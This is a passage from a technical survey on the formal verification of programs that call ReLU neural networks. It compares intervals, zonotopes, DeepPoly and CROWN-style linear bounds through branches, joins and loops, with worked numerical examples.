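| DeepSymbol | s, with s in [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Neurify | between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5 | [−0.5, 1] | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| Zonotope | 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25η | [−0.5, 1] | [−2, 2] |

Neurify gives a looser range for e than DeepSymbol, although it gives a tighter one for d. It bounds a and d by separate pairs of lines in x. When it subtracts them, it combines the upper line of one with the lower line of the other, as if y could have two values in the same run. DeepSymbol and the zonotope use a symbol for the uncertain part of y, so that part cancels in the subtraction.

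All forward methods depend on how many units are stable. On a digit classifier with 1,800 hidden units, Yang and colleagues counted the stable units, those whose sign the analysis could determine. With a tolerance of 0.1 on pixel values, plain intervals found 469 and symbolic propagation found 1,773. With a tolerance of 0.6, the counts fell to 177 and 263. At that tolerance, the bounds on one output for another image ran from about −71,000 to 79,000, too wide to prove anything.

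### DeepPoly and back-substitution

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, present DeepPoly, which avoids the problem with e by waiting before it substitutes. For each variable it stores one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of any earlier variables, not only the inputs, and also a numeric range. A linear step such as a := y + x gets a + 0 = y + x as both bounds, so it loses nothing. At an unstable ReLU, with input v in [l, u], the bounds are

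αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u/(u − l)·(v − l),

where the slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle around the bent line, and the choices α = 0 and α = 1 give its two lower edges.

DeepPoly computes a variable's numeric bounds by back-substitution. It starts from the variable's expression and replaces the most recent variables with their bounds, then the ones before them, until only inputs with known ranges remain. For a lower bound, it replaces a variable with its lower bound if the coefficient is positive and its upper bound if the coefficient is negative. For an upper bound, the choice is reversed. DeepPoly combines terms that contain the same variable before replacing it. In the longer program, e = a − d becomes (y + x) − (y − x) = 2x, so y cancels before DeepPoly uses its bounds.

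The same procedure continues through the last line of the running program. The assignment gives d = y − x, in which y has coefficient 1. Replacing y by its lower and upper bounds gives

d ≥ αx − x = (α − 1)x and d ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − x = 0.5 − 0.5x.

Over x in [−1, 1], the first expression is smallest at x = 1 and the second is largest at x = −1, so the range of d is [α − 1, 1]. With α = 1 it is [0, 1], which is exact, and with α = 0 it is [−1, 1]. Setting α = 1/2 gives the same result as Neurify and the zonotope.

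DeepPoly's creators already used this technique for a statement after the network, although their aim was to verify classifiers. Their example network has two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden layers and two outputs. The analysis finds that the first output lies in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1, 5.5], which does not prove that the first output is always larger. Singh and colleagues therefore append an assignment that computes the difference and back-substitute from there. A hidden unit that feeds both outputs cancels, and the bounds become [1, 4], which proves the property. (The exact range is [1, 3].)

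DeepPoly represents a network as a sequence of assignments, each setting one new variable. An assignment that computes a score difference has the same form as the program statement d := y − x. The domain can therefore handle the program's linear statements as well as the network, without any new rule.

### A slope for the line that uses the output

Any α between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1, whichever gives the enclosure with the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so DeepPoly picks 0 if the negative part of the input range is at least as long as the positive part, and 1 otherwise. In the running program both areas are 1, so it picks α = 0. This default rule gives [−1, 1] for d, which is worse than the zonotope's [−0.5, 1], although another α would give the exact range with the same amount of computation.

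As with zonotopes, the best slope depends on the later expression:

| Later expression | Exact range | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1/2, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| y − x | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y − x/2 | [0, 1/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| y + x | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−3/2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

In general, if the program computes cy + kx with c > 0, back-substitution gives the lower bound (cα + k)x. Its smallest value on [−1, 1] is −|cα + k|, so the best slope α is the number in [0, 1] closest to −k/c. This slope depends only on c and k, not on how well the line fits the ReLU.

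Even for a single expression, the best slope depends on what we want to prove. With α = 1, the bound d ≥ 0 has the best possible minimum, but it does not show that d exceeds 3/4 for any x. With α = 0, the bound d ≥ −x has a minimum of only −1 over the whole input range, but it proves d > 3/4 for every x below −3/4, which is exactly the set where the event occurs. Intermediate slopes do worse. At α = 1/8, the bound proves the event only for x below −6/7, and from α = 1/4 upwards it does not prove the event for any x.

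So the slope that is best for the range of d is useless for finding runs in which the event must happen. An analysis that reports only the numeric minimum would rank these slopes in the wrong order for that purpose.

One solution is to keep both lower bounds. Together they give d ≥ max(0, −x), and the right-hand side is exactly d. DeepPoly keeps only one inside the network because the number of bounds would multiply during substitution. If an expression contains p variables with positive coefficients, each with two lower bounds, there are 2^p ways to combine them, or about a million for p = 20. Instead of computing every combination, an analysis can run back-substitution twice, with a different set of slopes each time, and keep both results for d. Each result is sound by itself, and the work only doubles.

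The other solution is to search for good slopes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which it describes as a framework that chooses linear bounds for each unit separately, with Fast-Lin as a special case.

 CROWN still picks each line by a fixed rule for the unit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat all the slopes as adjustable parameters and tune them for the final output. Later work calls this method α-CROWN. Back-substitution gives a lower bound L(x, α) that is linear in the input x, and the method looks for

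the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α).

The inner minimum has a simple formula when the inputs form a box, so gradient ascent can be used to optimize α. Every α tried along the way gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. For the running program, the inner minimum is α − 1, which increases with α, so the search ends at α = 1 and returns the exact lower bound 0.

This works only if the search optimises the bound on d. If the network analyser optimises the lower bound of y instead, the inner minimum is −α and the search ends at α = 0. The resulting bounds on d are [−1, 1]. To find runs in which the event must occur, the search could maximise the bound on d at a chosen input instead. At x = −1 the bound is 1 − α, so the best slope is again 0.

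### Where zonotopes and DeepPoly differ

Neither zonotopes nor DeepPoly with its default slopes is always more precise. In the running program, the zonotope contains the point x = −1, y = −0.5, which DeepPoly excludes, so DeepPoly gives the tighter range for y, [0, 1] against [−0.5, 1]. DeepPoly's enclosure contains x = 1, y = 0, which the zonotope excludes, so the zonotope gives the tighter range for d, [−0.5, 1] against [−1, 1].

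Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on image classifiers and found it more precise than the zonotope tool DeepZ on every benchmark. Those experiments measured only whether a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to an image, so they don't show which domain is better for a program that uses the network's input again.

On feed-forward ReLU networks, CROWN with the best slopes bounds any one linear expression at least as tightly as DeepZ's zonotopes do, if both use the same ranges for the hidden units. DeepZ has the same precision as Fast-Lin on these networks, and Fast-Lin is one of the choices that CROWN allows, so a search over slopes includes DeepZ's result among its candidates.

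Symbolic linear bounds can be much tighter than a zonotope. In the previous section, the zonotope gave [−1, 2] for |x| − x, where the network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Back-substitution with lower-bound slopes α for ReLU(x) and β for ReLU(−x) gives the lower bound (α − β − 1)x. This is 0 when α = 1 and β = 0, and the upper bound is 1 − x, so the range is exactly [0, 2]. The quadratic rule gave the looser range [−1/4, 9/4].

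One practical advantage of the zonotope is that the same description of y can be used for every later linear expression. The best slopes of the symbolic bounds, by contrast, may differ from one line of the program to the next, and each new choice of slopes requires another pass through the network.

### What relaxing one unit at a time misses

The triangle is the smallest convex set around a single ReLU. Xu and colleagues, citing Salman and colleagues, explain that the slopes correspond to the dual variables of a linear program that constrains each unstable unit to its triangle. With the same ranges for the hidden units, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues can sometimes get a tighter bound than a standard linear program, but only because they also use the slopes to tighten those ranges.

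Bounding each unit with its own triangle leaves out relations between units. ReLU networks often need to carry a value x unchanged through a layer, which takes two units because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the program compute y₁ − y₂ − x, which is always 0. At x = 0, the triangles allow y₁ and y₂ to take any values between 0 and 1/2. They therefore allow y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = 0, so the upper bound cannot be below 1/2. By symmetry, the best range is [−1/2, 1/2], whichever slopes we use.

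The missing fact is the equation y₁ − y₂ = x. It is linear, so a relational domain could store it easily, but no rule that handles one unit at a time can derive it.

Splitting on the sign of a unit's input can recover such relations. Neurify splits the units that affect the output most and passes each case to a linear solver. Splitting all n unstable units gives an exact result but may produce 2^n cases. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of splitting with optimised linear bounds, which run well on graphics processors, and report speedups of about 30 times over a basic version that solves linear programs.

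Xu and colleagues also point out that bound propagation alone may not detect that a combination of signs is impossible. In the example with two units, x and −x cannot both be negative. If the analysis nevertheless sets both units to 0 and lets x range over [−1, 1], this impossible case contributes −x to the result, and the union grows to [−1, 1], which is worse than before the split. They therefore call a linear solver when they need to check whether a case can occur.

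### What has to cross the boundary

As with zonotopes, the network analyser must return its result in symbolic form. For the running program, it returns the bounds αx ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 as functions of the named variable x, rather than their numeric values. Back-substitution can then continue through earlier program lines. In the earlier example with p := 3 − x, this turns p + y into 3 − x + y, and α = 1 gives the exact range [3, 4].

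The link also matters at the network's input. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that ReluVal accepts only boxes as input sets.

 

In the earlier example with z := x and a network that computes ReLU(x − z), a box gives the output range [0, 2]. Continuing back-substitution past the network's inputs to the assignment z := x reduces x − z to 0, which shows that the output is exactly 0.

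The name must also refer to the right value. If the program overwrites x after the call, as a control loop does with x := x + y, the bound y ≥ x holds for the old x but can be false for the new one. For example, if x and y are both 1, the new x is 2. Miné's method rewrites or deletes every stored expression that mentions an overwritten variable. DeepPoly instead requires each variable to receive a value only once. A program analyser can do this by numbering the versions of x, so that the update becomes x₁ := x₀ + y and the bound on y still refers to x₀.

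Each bounding function also holds only on the input set for which the analysis derived it. At x = 2 the network outputs 2, but the upper bound 0.5x + 0.5 gives 1.5. An analyser that reuses the bounds at later calls must store the input range [−1, 1] with them and check at each call that the inputs lie in that range.

Bounds in terms of the network's inputs may still be too weak if the program compares several outputs. In DeepPoly's example network, with inputs x₁ and x₂, full back-substitution bounds the first output between 1 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, and the second between 0 and 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5. Subtracting these bounds gives the range [−1, 5.5] for the difference, the same as the plain numeric ranges gave. The proof that the difference is at least 1 depends on cancelling a hidden unit, which no longer appears in these bounds. The network analyser would have to return its bounds on the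 hidden units too, or accept the program's expression and back-substitute from there.

The second option also solves the problem of choosing slopes, because the analyser then has the expression to optimise. It does not fit the interface of Christakis and colleagues, where the network analysis finishes before the program analyser reaches the next line. An analyser that keeps that order could return a few bounding functions with different slopes, such as y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and let the program's domain combine them.

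DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a tiny interval that covers the rounding error, and Miné uses linear expressions with interval coefficients for the same purpose in programs. The two analysers could therefore exchange bounds in a common format and remain sound despite rounding.

### The cost of forward and backward passes

A forward method stores two rows of coefficients for each unit, with one coefficient in each row for each of the network's m inputs. Computing these rows takes about 2n²m multiplications for a layer of n units that follows another layer of n units. A later program line that uses the output takes very little computation, since it only adds expressions in m variables.

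Back-substitution for one variable takes time proportional to n²L, where L is the number of layers. DeepPoly needs a numeric range for every hidden unit to determine whether the unit is stable, so it repeats back-substitution for up to nL variables, and the total time grows as n³L². Each later program line requires another pass back through the network, but the analysis can reuse the ranges of the hidden units.

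The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and 5 outputs. Counting only the products of weights, a forward pass takes about 130,000 multiplications and full back-substitution about 2.8 million. Either takes a computer a fraction of a second. Forward passes lose their advantage on images, where m may be in the hundreds or thousands. Singh and colleagues also describe stopping DeepPoly's back-substitution after a few layers and using the numeric ranges found there. This saves time but drops all links to earlier layers, including the link to the program's variables.

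Recent software has made back-substitution practical for very large networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, present Scepter, which ran DeepPoly on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. In their tests, the largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000. Which coefficients can be nonzero depends only on the network's architecture, so Scepter computes this in advance and generates code that it can reuse for any input region. This suits input splitting, which analyzes the same network many times. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter used splitting to prove 68 properties on which an older implementation ran out of time. A program that calls one network in a loop also requires repeated analyses, because each call gives the network a new set of inputs.

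## Branches, merges and loops after the network call

In the examples so far, the same lines run after the network call every time. Real programs also branch on the values of their variables. If a branch runs only when x > 0, the analysis can assume x is positive there, and if it has kept track of how y depends on x, it can narrow the range of y as well.

### What a test on one variable implies for the other

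Suppose the running program ends with a branch:

```
x ~ Uniform(-1, 1)
y := ReLU(x)
if x > 0 then z := y - x
         else z := y
```

For positive x the network outputs x, so z is x − x = 0. For all other x the network outputs 0, so z is 0 again.

An interval analysis narrows x to [0, 1] in the first arm but leaves y at [0, 1] because it doesn't track how the two are related, so it puts z = y − x in [−1, 1]. In the zonotope, the test restricts ε to [0, 1], so z lies in [−0.5, 0.5], as we found earlier for this half of the inputs. The linear bounds y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 give 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, and since x ≥ 0, z lies in [0, 0.5].

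The relational results still contain some error because the lines bounding the ReLU must cover all of [−1, 1]. Analysing the network again on the narrowed input [0, 1] removes this error. The ReLU is stable on that range, so both relational domains give y = x, and z is exactly 0. Interval analysis again gives [0, 1] for y, so z stays at [−1, 1].

| Method | z if x > 0 | z if x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
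| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Zonotope | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Linear bounds (y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| Intervals, network analysed again | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| Zonotope or linear bounds, network analysed again | 0 | 0 |

If the program has changed x since the call, the analysis first has to translate the test into a condition on the old x.

Narrowing a variable's range to fit the branch condition before approximating also tightens the bounds on ordinary nonlinear arithmetic. In an example from Goubault and Putot (2013), *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, x lies in [1, 3] and one branch computes x² if x ≤ 2. The exact range of x² in that branch is [1, 4]. An approximation fitted to the whole range of x gives [0, 5], while one fitted to the narrowed range, [1, 2], gives [0.75, 4].

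A test on the output can also narrow the input. If the test y > 1/2 succeeds, x must also be greater than 1/2. Intervals narrow y to [1/2, 1] but don't narrow x. The upper linear bound gives 1/2 < y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so x > 0, and the zonotope implies the same. This is weaker than x > 1/2, but it makes the unit stable. A second analysis on [0, 1] then gives y = x, so the test gives x > 1/2 exactly.

### How a domain stores a test

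Cutting a zonotope with a straight line usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, and there is no best zonotope that encloses it. In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) therefore keep the affine forms unchanged and store the test as a constraint on the noise symbols. They call the result a constrained affine set and represent the constraints in a second domain, such as intervals or polyhedra.

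In the main example, x lies in [0, 10] and the program sets y := x² − x. If y ≥ 0, it sets y := x/10, and otherwise it sets y := x² + 2. Before the test, the affine forms are x = 5 + 5ε₁ and y = 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂. The second branch runs only when y is negative, which requires ε₁ ≤ −0.444, so x is at most about 2.8. The exact limit is 1. Approximating x² again on this smaller range gives [0, 9.72] for the final y, compared with an exact range of [0, 3]. The other domains tested, including polyhedra and unconstrained zonotopes, gave [0, 102] or worse.

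The domain used for the constraints determines how much of a test the analysis keeps. In the running program, y > 1/2 becomes 2ε + η > 1. Intervals record only that ε is positive and do not narrow the range of η. The affine form then gives y the range [0, 1], even though y must exceed 1/2 on this branch. A polyhedron stores the whole inequality and gives [1/2, 1], but the analysis has to solve a linear program for every range it needs.

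Ghorbal and colleagues implemented tests only with interval constraints, and their results are mixed. On a piecewise approximation of the cosine, constrained zonotopes found the exact range [−1, 1], while unconstrained ones gave [−4.43, 4.71]. In two other programs, the task is to find which inputs a function maps to 1, the same kind of problem as our test on y. For a piecewise linear function, the only such input is 0.1. Constrained zonotopes gave [0.1, 1], polyhedra [0.1, 0.4] and unconstrained zonotopes [−1, 1]. For a piecewise quadratic function, the answer is 0.36, and neither constrained zonotopes nor polyhedra gave a tighter range than [−0.8, 1].

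With symbolic linear bounds, a test on an output turns into a linear inequality on the inputs, as it did for y > 1/2. *PREMAP* (2024) uses such bounds to approximate the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. The inequality may be useful even if it doesn't narrow the range of any single input. For example, one unit from the small layer in the first section computes w = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. Its input v = x₁ − x₂ + 2 lies in [−1, 1], so w ≤ 0.5v + 0.5. If the program tests w > 1/2, then v > 0, or x₁ > x₂ − 2. This removes the half of the input square on one side of its diagonal, but each input can still take almost any value in its original range.

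Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, offer two ways to use such an inequality. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, with a simple formula for each side, and in this example it achieves nothing. Complete clipping uses the inequality directly to tighten the bounds on hidden units. For inputs in a box with centre m and half-widths r, and one constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, the smallest value of a·x + c is the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

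(a + βg)·m − Σ|aⱼ + βgⱼ|rⱼ + c + βh.

Only the number β is unknown, so we can find its best value by sorting the points where a term changes sign. To bound v in the example, we set a = (1, −1), c = 2, g = (−1, 1) and h = −2, and the expression simplifies to −|1 − β|. This gives the old lower bound of −1 at β = 0 and raises it to 0 at β = 1, so the unit is stable and w equals v. The test now means v > 1/2, which implies x₁ > 1/2 and x₂ < 5/2, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area.

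After a test, the analysis can either evaluate its old linear bounds on the smaller box or derive new ones in a full new pass. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with up to 1,600 unstable units, evaluating the old bounds takes 0.3 seconds and a full new pass takes 10 seconds. The old bounds may be looser than necessary. In the first program, they give [0, 0.5] for z, while a new pass gives 0.

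One round of narrowing is often too little in deep networks. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) note that once the output is constrained, the bounds on every layer can depend on later layers as well as earlier ones. Their method, INVPROP, therefore goes through the layers repeatedly. In one of their examples, a controlled object with position p and velocity v moves to position p + v + 0.5u and velocity v + u, where u is the network's output for the state (p, v). They ask which states lead into an obstacle. This condition involves both the network's input and its output, since the next state depends on both. INVPROP's enclosure of those states was more than 2,500 times tighter than earlier work's and took less than half the time to compute. In one test, repeated tightening alone reduced the enclosure's volume by about four orders of magnitude.

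Another way to record a test is path splitting, in which the analysis keeps a separate state for each outcome and continues with both. Network verifiers do this with ReLU units. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search tree in which each decision fixes whether one unit is on or off, and the verifier computes new bounds at each node. The same tree can also include a program's branches as decisions.

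### Merging the arms of a branch

After a branch, an analysis usually merges the states from the two arms into one. The operation, called a join, must return a description that covers both. Here is a program in which a coin decides whether to call the network:

```
x ~ Uniform(-1, 1)
if a fair coin shows heads then y := ReLU(x)
                           else y := 0
d := y - x
```

If the coin lands heads, d lies in [0, 1], and if it lands tails, d = −x lies in [−1, 1], so the exact range of d is [−1, 1]. Interval analysis merges the values of y from the two branches, [0, 1] and 0, into [0, 1], and gives the wider range [−1, 2] for d.

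In the zonotope, the heads arm has y = 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25η and the tails arm has y = 0. Goubault and Putot give two joins. The one that needs less computation keeps, for each noise symbol, whichever coefficient is closer to 0, or 0 if the signs differ, and adds a new symbol θ to cover the rest. It worked well on their function x ± 1 because x has coefficient 1 in both arms. In the coin program, the coefficient of ε is 0.5 in one arm and 0 in the other, so the join drops ε and returns y = 0.25 + 0.75θ. This loses the link to x, and the bound on d becomes [−1.5, 2]. That is wider than the interval result because the form for y started from the loose range [−0.5, 1].

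The other join averages the coefficients and uses θ to cover half of each difference, which gives y = 0.125 + 0.25ε + 0.125η + 0.5θ. This keeps half of the link, and d lies in [−1.25, 1.5].

Later versions of the domain differ in how they handle this case, where one arm's range, the single value 0, lies strictly inside the other's. The algorithm of Ghorbal and colleagues returns a form without any input symbols, so it also gives [−1.5, 2]. *Modular Static Analysis with Zonotopes*, by Goubault, Putot and Védrine, switches to averaging in exactly this case. FLUCTUAT keeps an ordinary interval next to each affine form, and intersecting the averaged result with the interval result would give [−1, 1.5].

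A zonotope can do better than either join here. Any coefficient for ε is sound if the θ term is large enough to cover both branches. If we keep the network's coefficient of 0.5, the remainder lies in [0, 0.5] for heads and in [−0.5, 0.5] for tails. So y = 0.5ε + 0.5θ covers both, and d = −0.5ε + 0.5θ has the exact range [−1, 1]. As with the slope for a single ReLU, getting the exact range for d makes the range for y looser.

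Linear bounds need no adjustment if the analysis describes the network by 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The value y = 0 satisfies both inequalities for every x in [−1, 1], so the bounds still hold after the merge. They give −x ≤ d ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, and hence the exact range.

| Merge | Description of y | Range of y | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotope, smaller coefficient | 0.25 + 0.75θ | [−0.5, 1] | [−1.5, 2] |
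| Zonotope, average | 0.125 + 0.25ε + 0.125η + 0.5θ | [−0.75, 1] | [−1.25, 1.5] |
| Zonotope, network's coefficient | 0.5ε + 0.5θ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds | between 0 and 0.5x + 0.5 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |

Bounds from one arm generally do not hold in the other. To cover both arms, the analysis can take either upper bound and raise it by the most that the other exceeds it on the input set. Similarly, it can take either lower bound and reduce it by the most that it exceeds the other. For example, if the analysis had stored y ≥ x for the heads arm, it would have to lower that bound to y ≥ x − 1, because x can be 1 while y is 0 in the other arm.

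Joins can also break links between variables that change together. *An accurate join for zonotopes, preserving affine input/output relations* (Goubault, Le Gall and Putot, 2012) gives an example in which x₁ = 2 + ε₁ and x₂ = 2 + ε₂, and one arm adds 2 to both variables. Merging the variables separately gives 3 + ε₁ + η₁ and 3 + ε₂ + η₂, which widens the difference x₂ − x₁ from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4]. The paper's global join first finds linear equations that hold in both arms, here x₁ − x₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. It then rebuilds the two variables with a single shared symbol η, which makes the difference exact. For the coin program, it finds no equation involving y, because y depends on x in only one arm.

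### Merging later

An analysis can avoid most of this loss by computing d := y − x in each arm before merging. The zonotope then gives [−0.5, 1] for heads and [−1, 1] for tails. Their union, [−1, 1], is the exact range, regardless of which join the analysis would have used for y.

Waiting to merge also matters if the program tests the coin again. If a later line uses d only when the coin was heads, the exact range of d there is [0, 1], and an analysis that still has a separate state for heads can prove it. If the states have been merged without keeping the coin's value, even the best result in the table is [−1, 1].

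The drawback is the number of paths, which is about a million for a program with 20 coin flips, and the network may add more cases to each. However, many combinations are impossible. In the first program of this section, the test on x and the two cases of the ReLU give four combinations, but x > 0 rules out the case where the unit is off, and x < 0 rules out the case where it is on. An analysis that tightens its bounds after every decision can discard such paths early. Zhou and colleagues used clipping to reduce the number of cases by 96% in some of their experiments, though the number is still exponential in the worst case.

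A sensible compromise is to merge after the last line that combines y with x, because the rest of the program often needs only the ranges of that line's results. Finding that line requires looking ahead in the program, which an analyser that finishes each statement before reading the next doesn't do.

Some domains can represent both arms of a branch in one object. Goubault and Putot suggest tying the symbol that a join introduces to the branch, so that −1 stands for one arm and 1 for the other. For their function x ± 1, the analysis would then find that f(x) − x is either −1 or 1, rather than any value from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope includes such two-valued symbols, and *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) gives a formula for the exact union of two of them. Finding an exact range afterwards means searching over the two-valued symbols, so the case analysis happens when the bounds are computed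 instead of when the program is analysed.

### Loops with no fixed number of rounds

If a loop runs a known number of times, an analysis can unroll it into one graph, as Akinwande and colleagues do. Otherwise, the analysis needs an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and that the loop body never leaves. The standard method pushes the current set through the body, joins the result with the current set, and repeats until the set stops growing.

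This search may never end. If x starts in [0, 1] and the body sets x := x/2 + 1, the sets are [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on, never reaching [0, 2]. Widening ensures that the search ends by skipping to a larger set. For example, an analysis might move any growing upper bound to the next power of two. It then tries [0, 2], which the body maps to [1, 2]. This lies inside [0, 2], so the search stops. If no finite candidate works, the analysis allows the variable any value.

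Keeping the link between a network's input and output can determine whether an analysis finds a finite invariant. In the earlier feedback loop x := x + u/2, the network ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) computes u = −x, and x starts in [−1, 1]. Intervals give [−1.5, 1.5] after one round. Every larger box grows by the same factor, so widening ends with no bound. The zonotope gives u = −ε − 0.25η₁ + 0.25η₂, so the next x is 0.5ε − 0.125η₁ + 0.125η₂. This lies in [−0.75, 0.75], inside the starting set, so one round is enough to prove that x never leaves [−1, 1].

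Now let a coin decide in each round whether the controller's command arrives or u is 0, much like the environment noise in Racetrack. The true x still never leaves [−1, 1], but the result depends on how the analysis merges the two values of u:

| Merge | Next x | Shows that x stays in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1.5, 1.5] | no |
| Zonotope, smaller coefficient | [−1.75, 1.75] | no |
| Zonotope, average | [−1.25, 1.25] | no |
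| Zonotope, network's coefficient | [−1, 1] | yes |
| Linear bounds | [−1, 1] | yes |
| Zonotope, arms checked separately after the update | [−0.75, 0.75] and [−1, 1] | yes |

The join that keeps the smaller coefficient does worst here, yet Goubault and Putot introduced it partly for loops. It creates fewer symbols than averaging, which often makes the sequence of sets settle sooner. The global join can help when variables advance together. In an example by Goubault and colleagues, x starts in [0, 4] and a counter i starts at 0. Each round adds 1 to both while i ≤ 5. If the variables are merged separately, the sequence never settles without widening. The global join gives the bound 0 ≤ x − i ≤ 4 throughout the loop, so x is at most 10.

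### Checking containment with CH-Zonotope

To know when to stop, the analysis has to check whether one set contains another. For boxes this only requires comparing endpoints. For general zonotopes the exact check is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and each round also adds symbols. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, designed the CH-Zonotope domain to solve both problems. It describes p variables by

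a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where a is the centre, ν holds the shared noise symbols and η holds one private symbol per variable. The ReLU rule puts its errors into b. The next matrix multiplication turns these into shared symbols, so A gains columns. From time to time the analysis replaces A by a square, invertible matrix that covers at least as much, which keeps the size of the description constant.

An invertible A makes containment easy to check. The set with a, A and b contains the set with a′, A′ and b′ if, in every row,

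|A⁻¹A′|·1 + |A⁻¹diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|·1 ≤ 1,

where 1 on the left is a vector of ones. The first term expresses the inner set's generators in terms of the outer set's and adds up their sizes. The second covers any shift of the centre or excess in the private part that b cannot absorb. In the feedback loop without the coin, A = 1 and A′ = (0.5, −0.125, 0.125), so the sum is 0.75 and the check succeeds. The check is sound but can miss a true containment. If we write the outer set [−1, 1] as 0.5ν + 0.5η, it rejects the inner set 0.8ν, because 0.8/0.5 is greater than 1.

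Müller and colleagues apply the domain to networks that contain a loop. A monDEQ, or monotone operator deep equilibrium model, applies one layer repeatedly until its internal state s stops changing, then computes its output from that final state. The usual joins would collect every intermediate state, though only the final one affects the output. The analysis therefore applies the layer without joins until the new set of states lies inside the previous one. They prove that the new set then contains all the final states, provided that the real iteration always converges to a unique final state for each input. Further rounds remain sound and usually tighten the result.

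In the feedback loop without the coin, joins keep the set at [−1, 1] forever, which is correct for all the states the loop visits. Without joins, each round multiplies the bound by 0.75, so ten rounds reduce it to about 0.06, close to the final state 0. On a small monDEQ, the method without joins proved the class for a region of inputs, but the method with joins could not. The paper's tool, Craft, was about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for monDEQs and handled networks about ten times larger, and its certified accuracy was 25% higher.

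The proof does not cover every program that calls a network in a loop. A controller may never settle. A program that checks for a crash in each round depends on the intermediate states, so a proof about it needs an ordinary invariant.

The containment check compares sets of values, so an invariant alone can lose the link between the final state and the input. Suppose a loop repeats s := (s + x)/2, where x and s both start in [−1, 1] and the analysis represents x by the symbol ε. The state converges to x, so s − x approaches 0. The check succeeds immediately with s in [−1, 1], but if the analysis then represents s by a new symbol σ, it can only bound s − x by [−2, 2]. Analyzing more rounds of the loop restores the link, because each round adds more of ε to s. After one round s is 0.5σ + 0.5ε, after two it is 0.25σ + 0.75ε, and the range of s − x halves each time. This works as long as the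 analysis keeps ε as a separate symbol during those rounds.

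## Analysing program and network as one computation graph

The methods described so far keep two analysers and improve the information they exchange. Another approach analyses the program and network together. If every loop runs a known number of times, an analysis can unroll the whole program into a computation graph, where each node performs one simple operation and each edge carries a value from one node to the next. The network's units become nodes, as do the program's additions and multiplications.

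The graph of the running program has an input node x, a ReLU node y and a subtraction node d. One edge goes from x to the ReLU, and another goes straight from x to the subtraction. The second edge is the link that an interface drops. Keeping this edge in the graph does not guarantee a good bound. If each edge carries an interval, the subtraction node receives [0, 1] and [−1, 1] and returns [−1, 2], exactly as two separate tools would. Using linear bounds in x instead can tighten the result to [0, 1].

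The inputs of the graph are the program's random draws and any unknown starting values. In the earlier example with z := x, the only input is x, so the equation z = x needs no special treatment. This helps because α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, accepts only boxes as input sets, as Li, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). An if statement does not fit directly into such a graph. The simplest solution is path splitting, which builds one graph for each path and adds the path's tests as constraints.

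### Linear bounds on a general graph

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended CROWN from layered networks to arbitrary graphs without cycles. They call this family of methods linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. If X stands for all the inputs and h(X) for the value of the final node, LiRPA finds coefficients W and W′ and constants b and b′ such that

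W·X + b ≤ h(X) ≤ W′·X + b′ for every X in the input set.

In forward mode, every node gets such bounds in terms of X, and the analysis passes them on towards the output. Backward mode is the back-substitution of DeepPoly and CROWN, applied to a graph. It maintains an inequality of the form

A₁h₁(X) + A₂h₂(X) + ... + c ≤ h(X),

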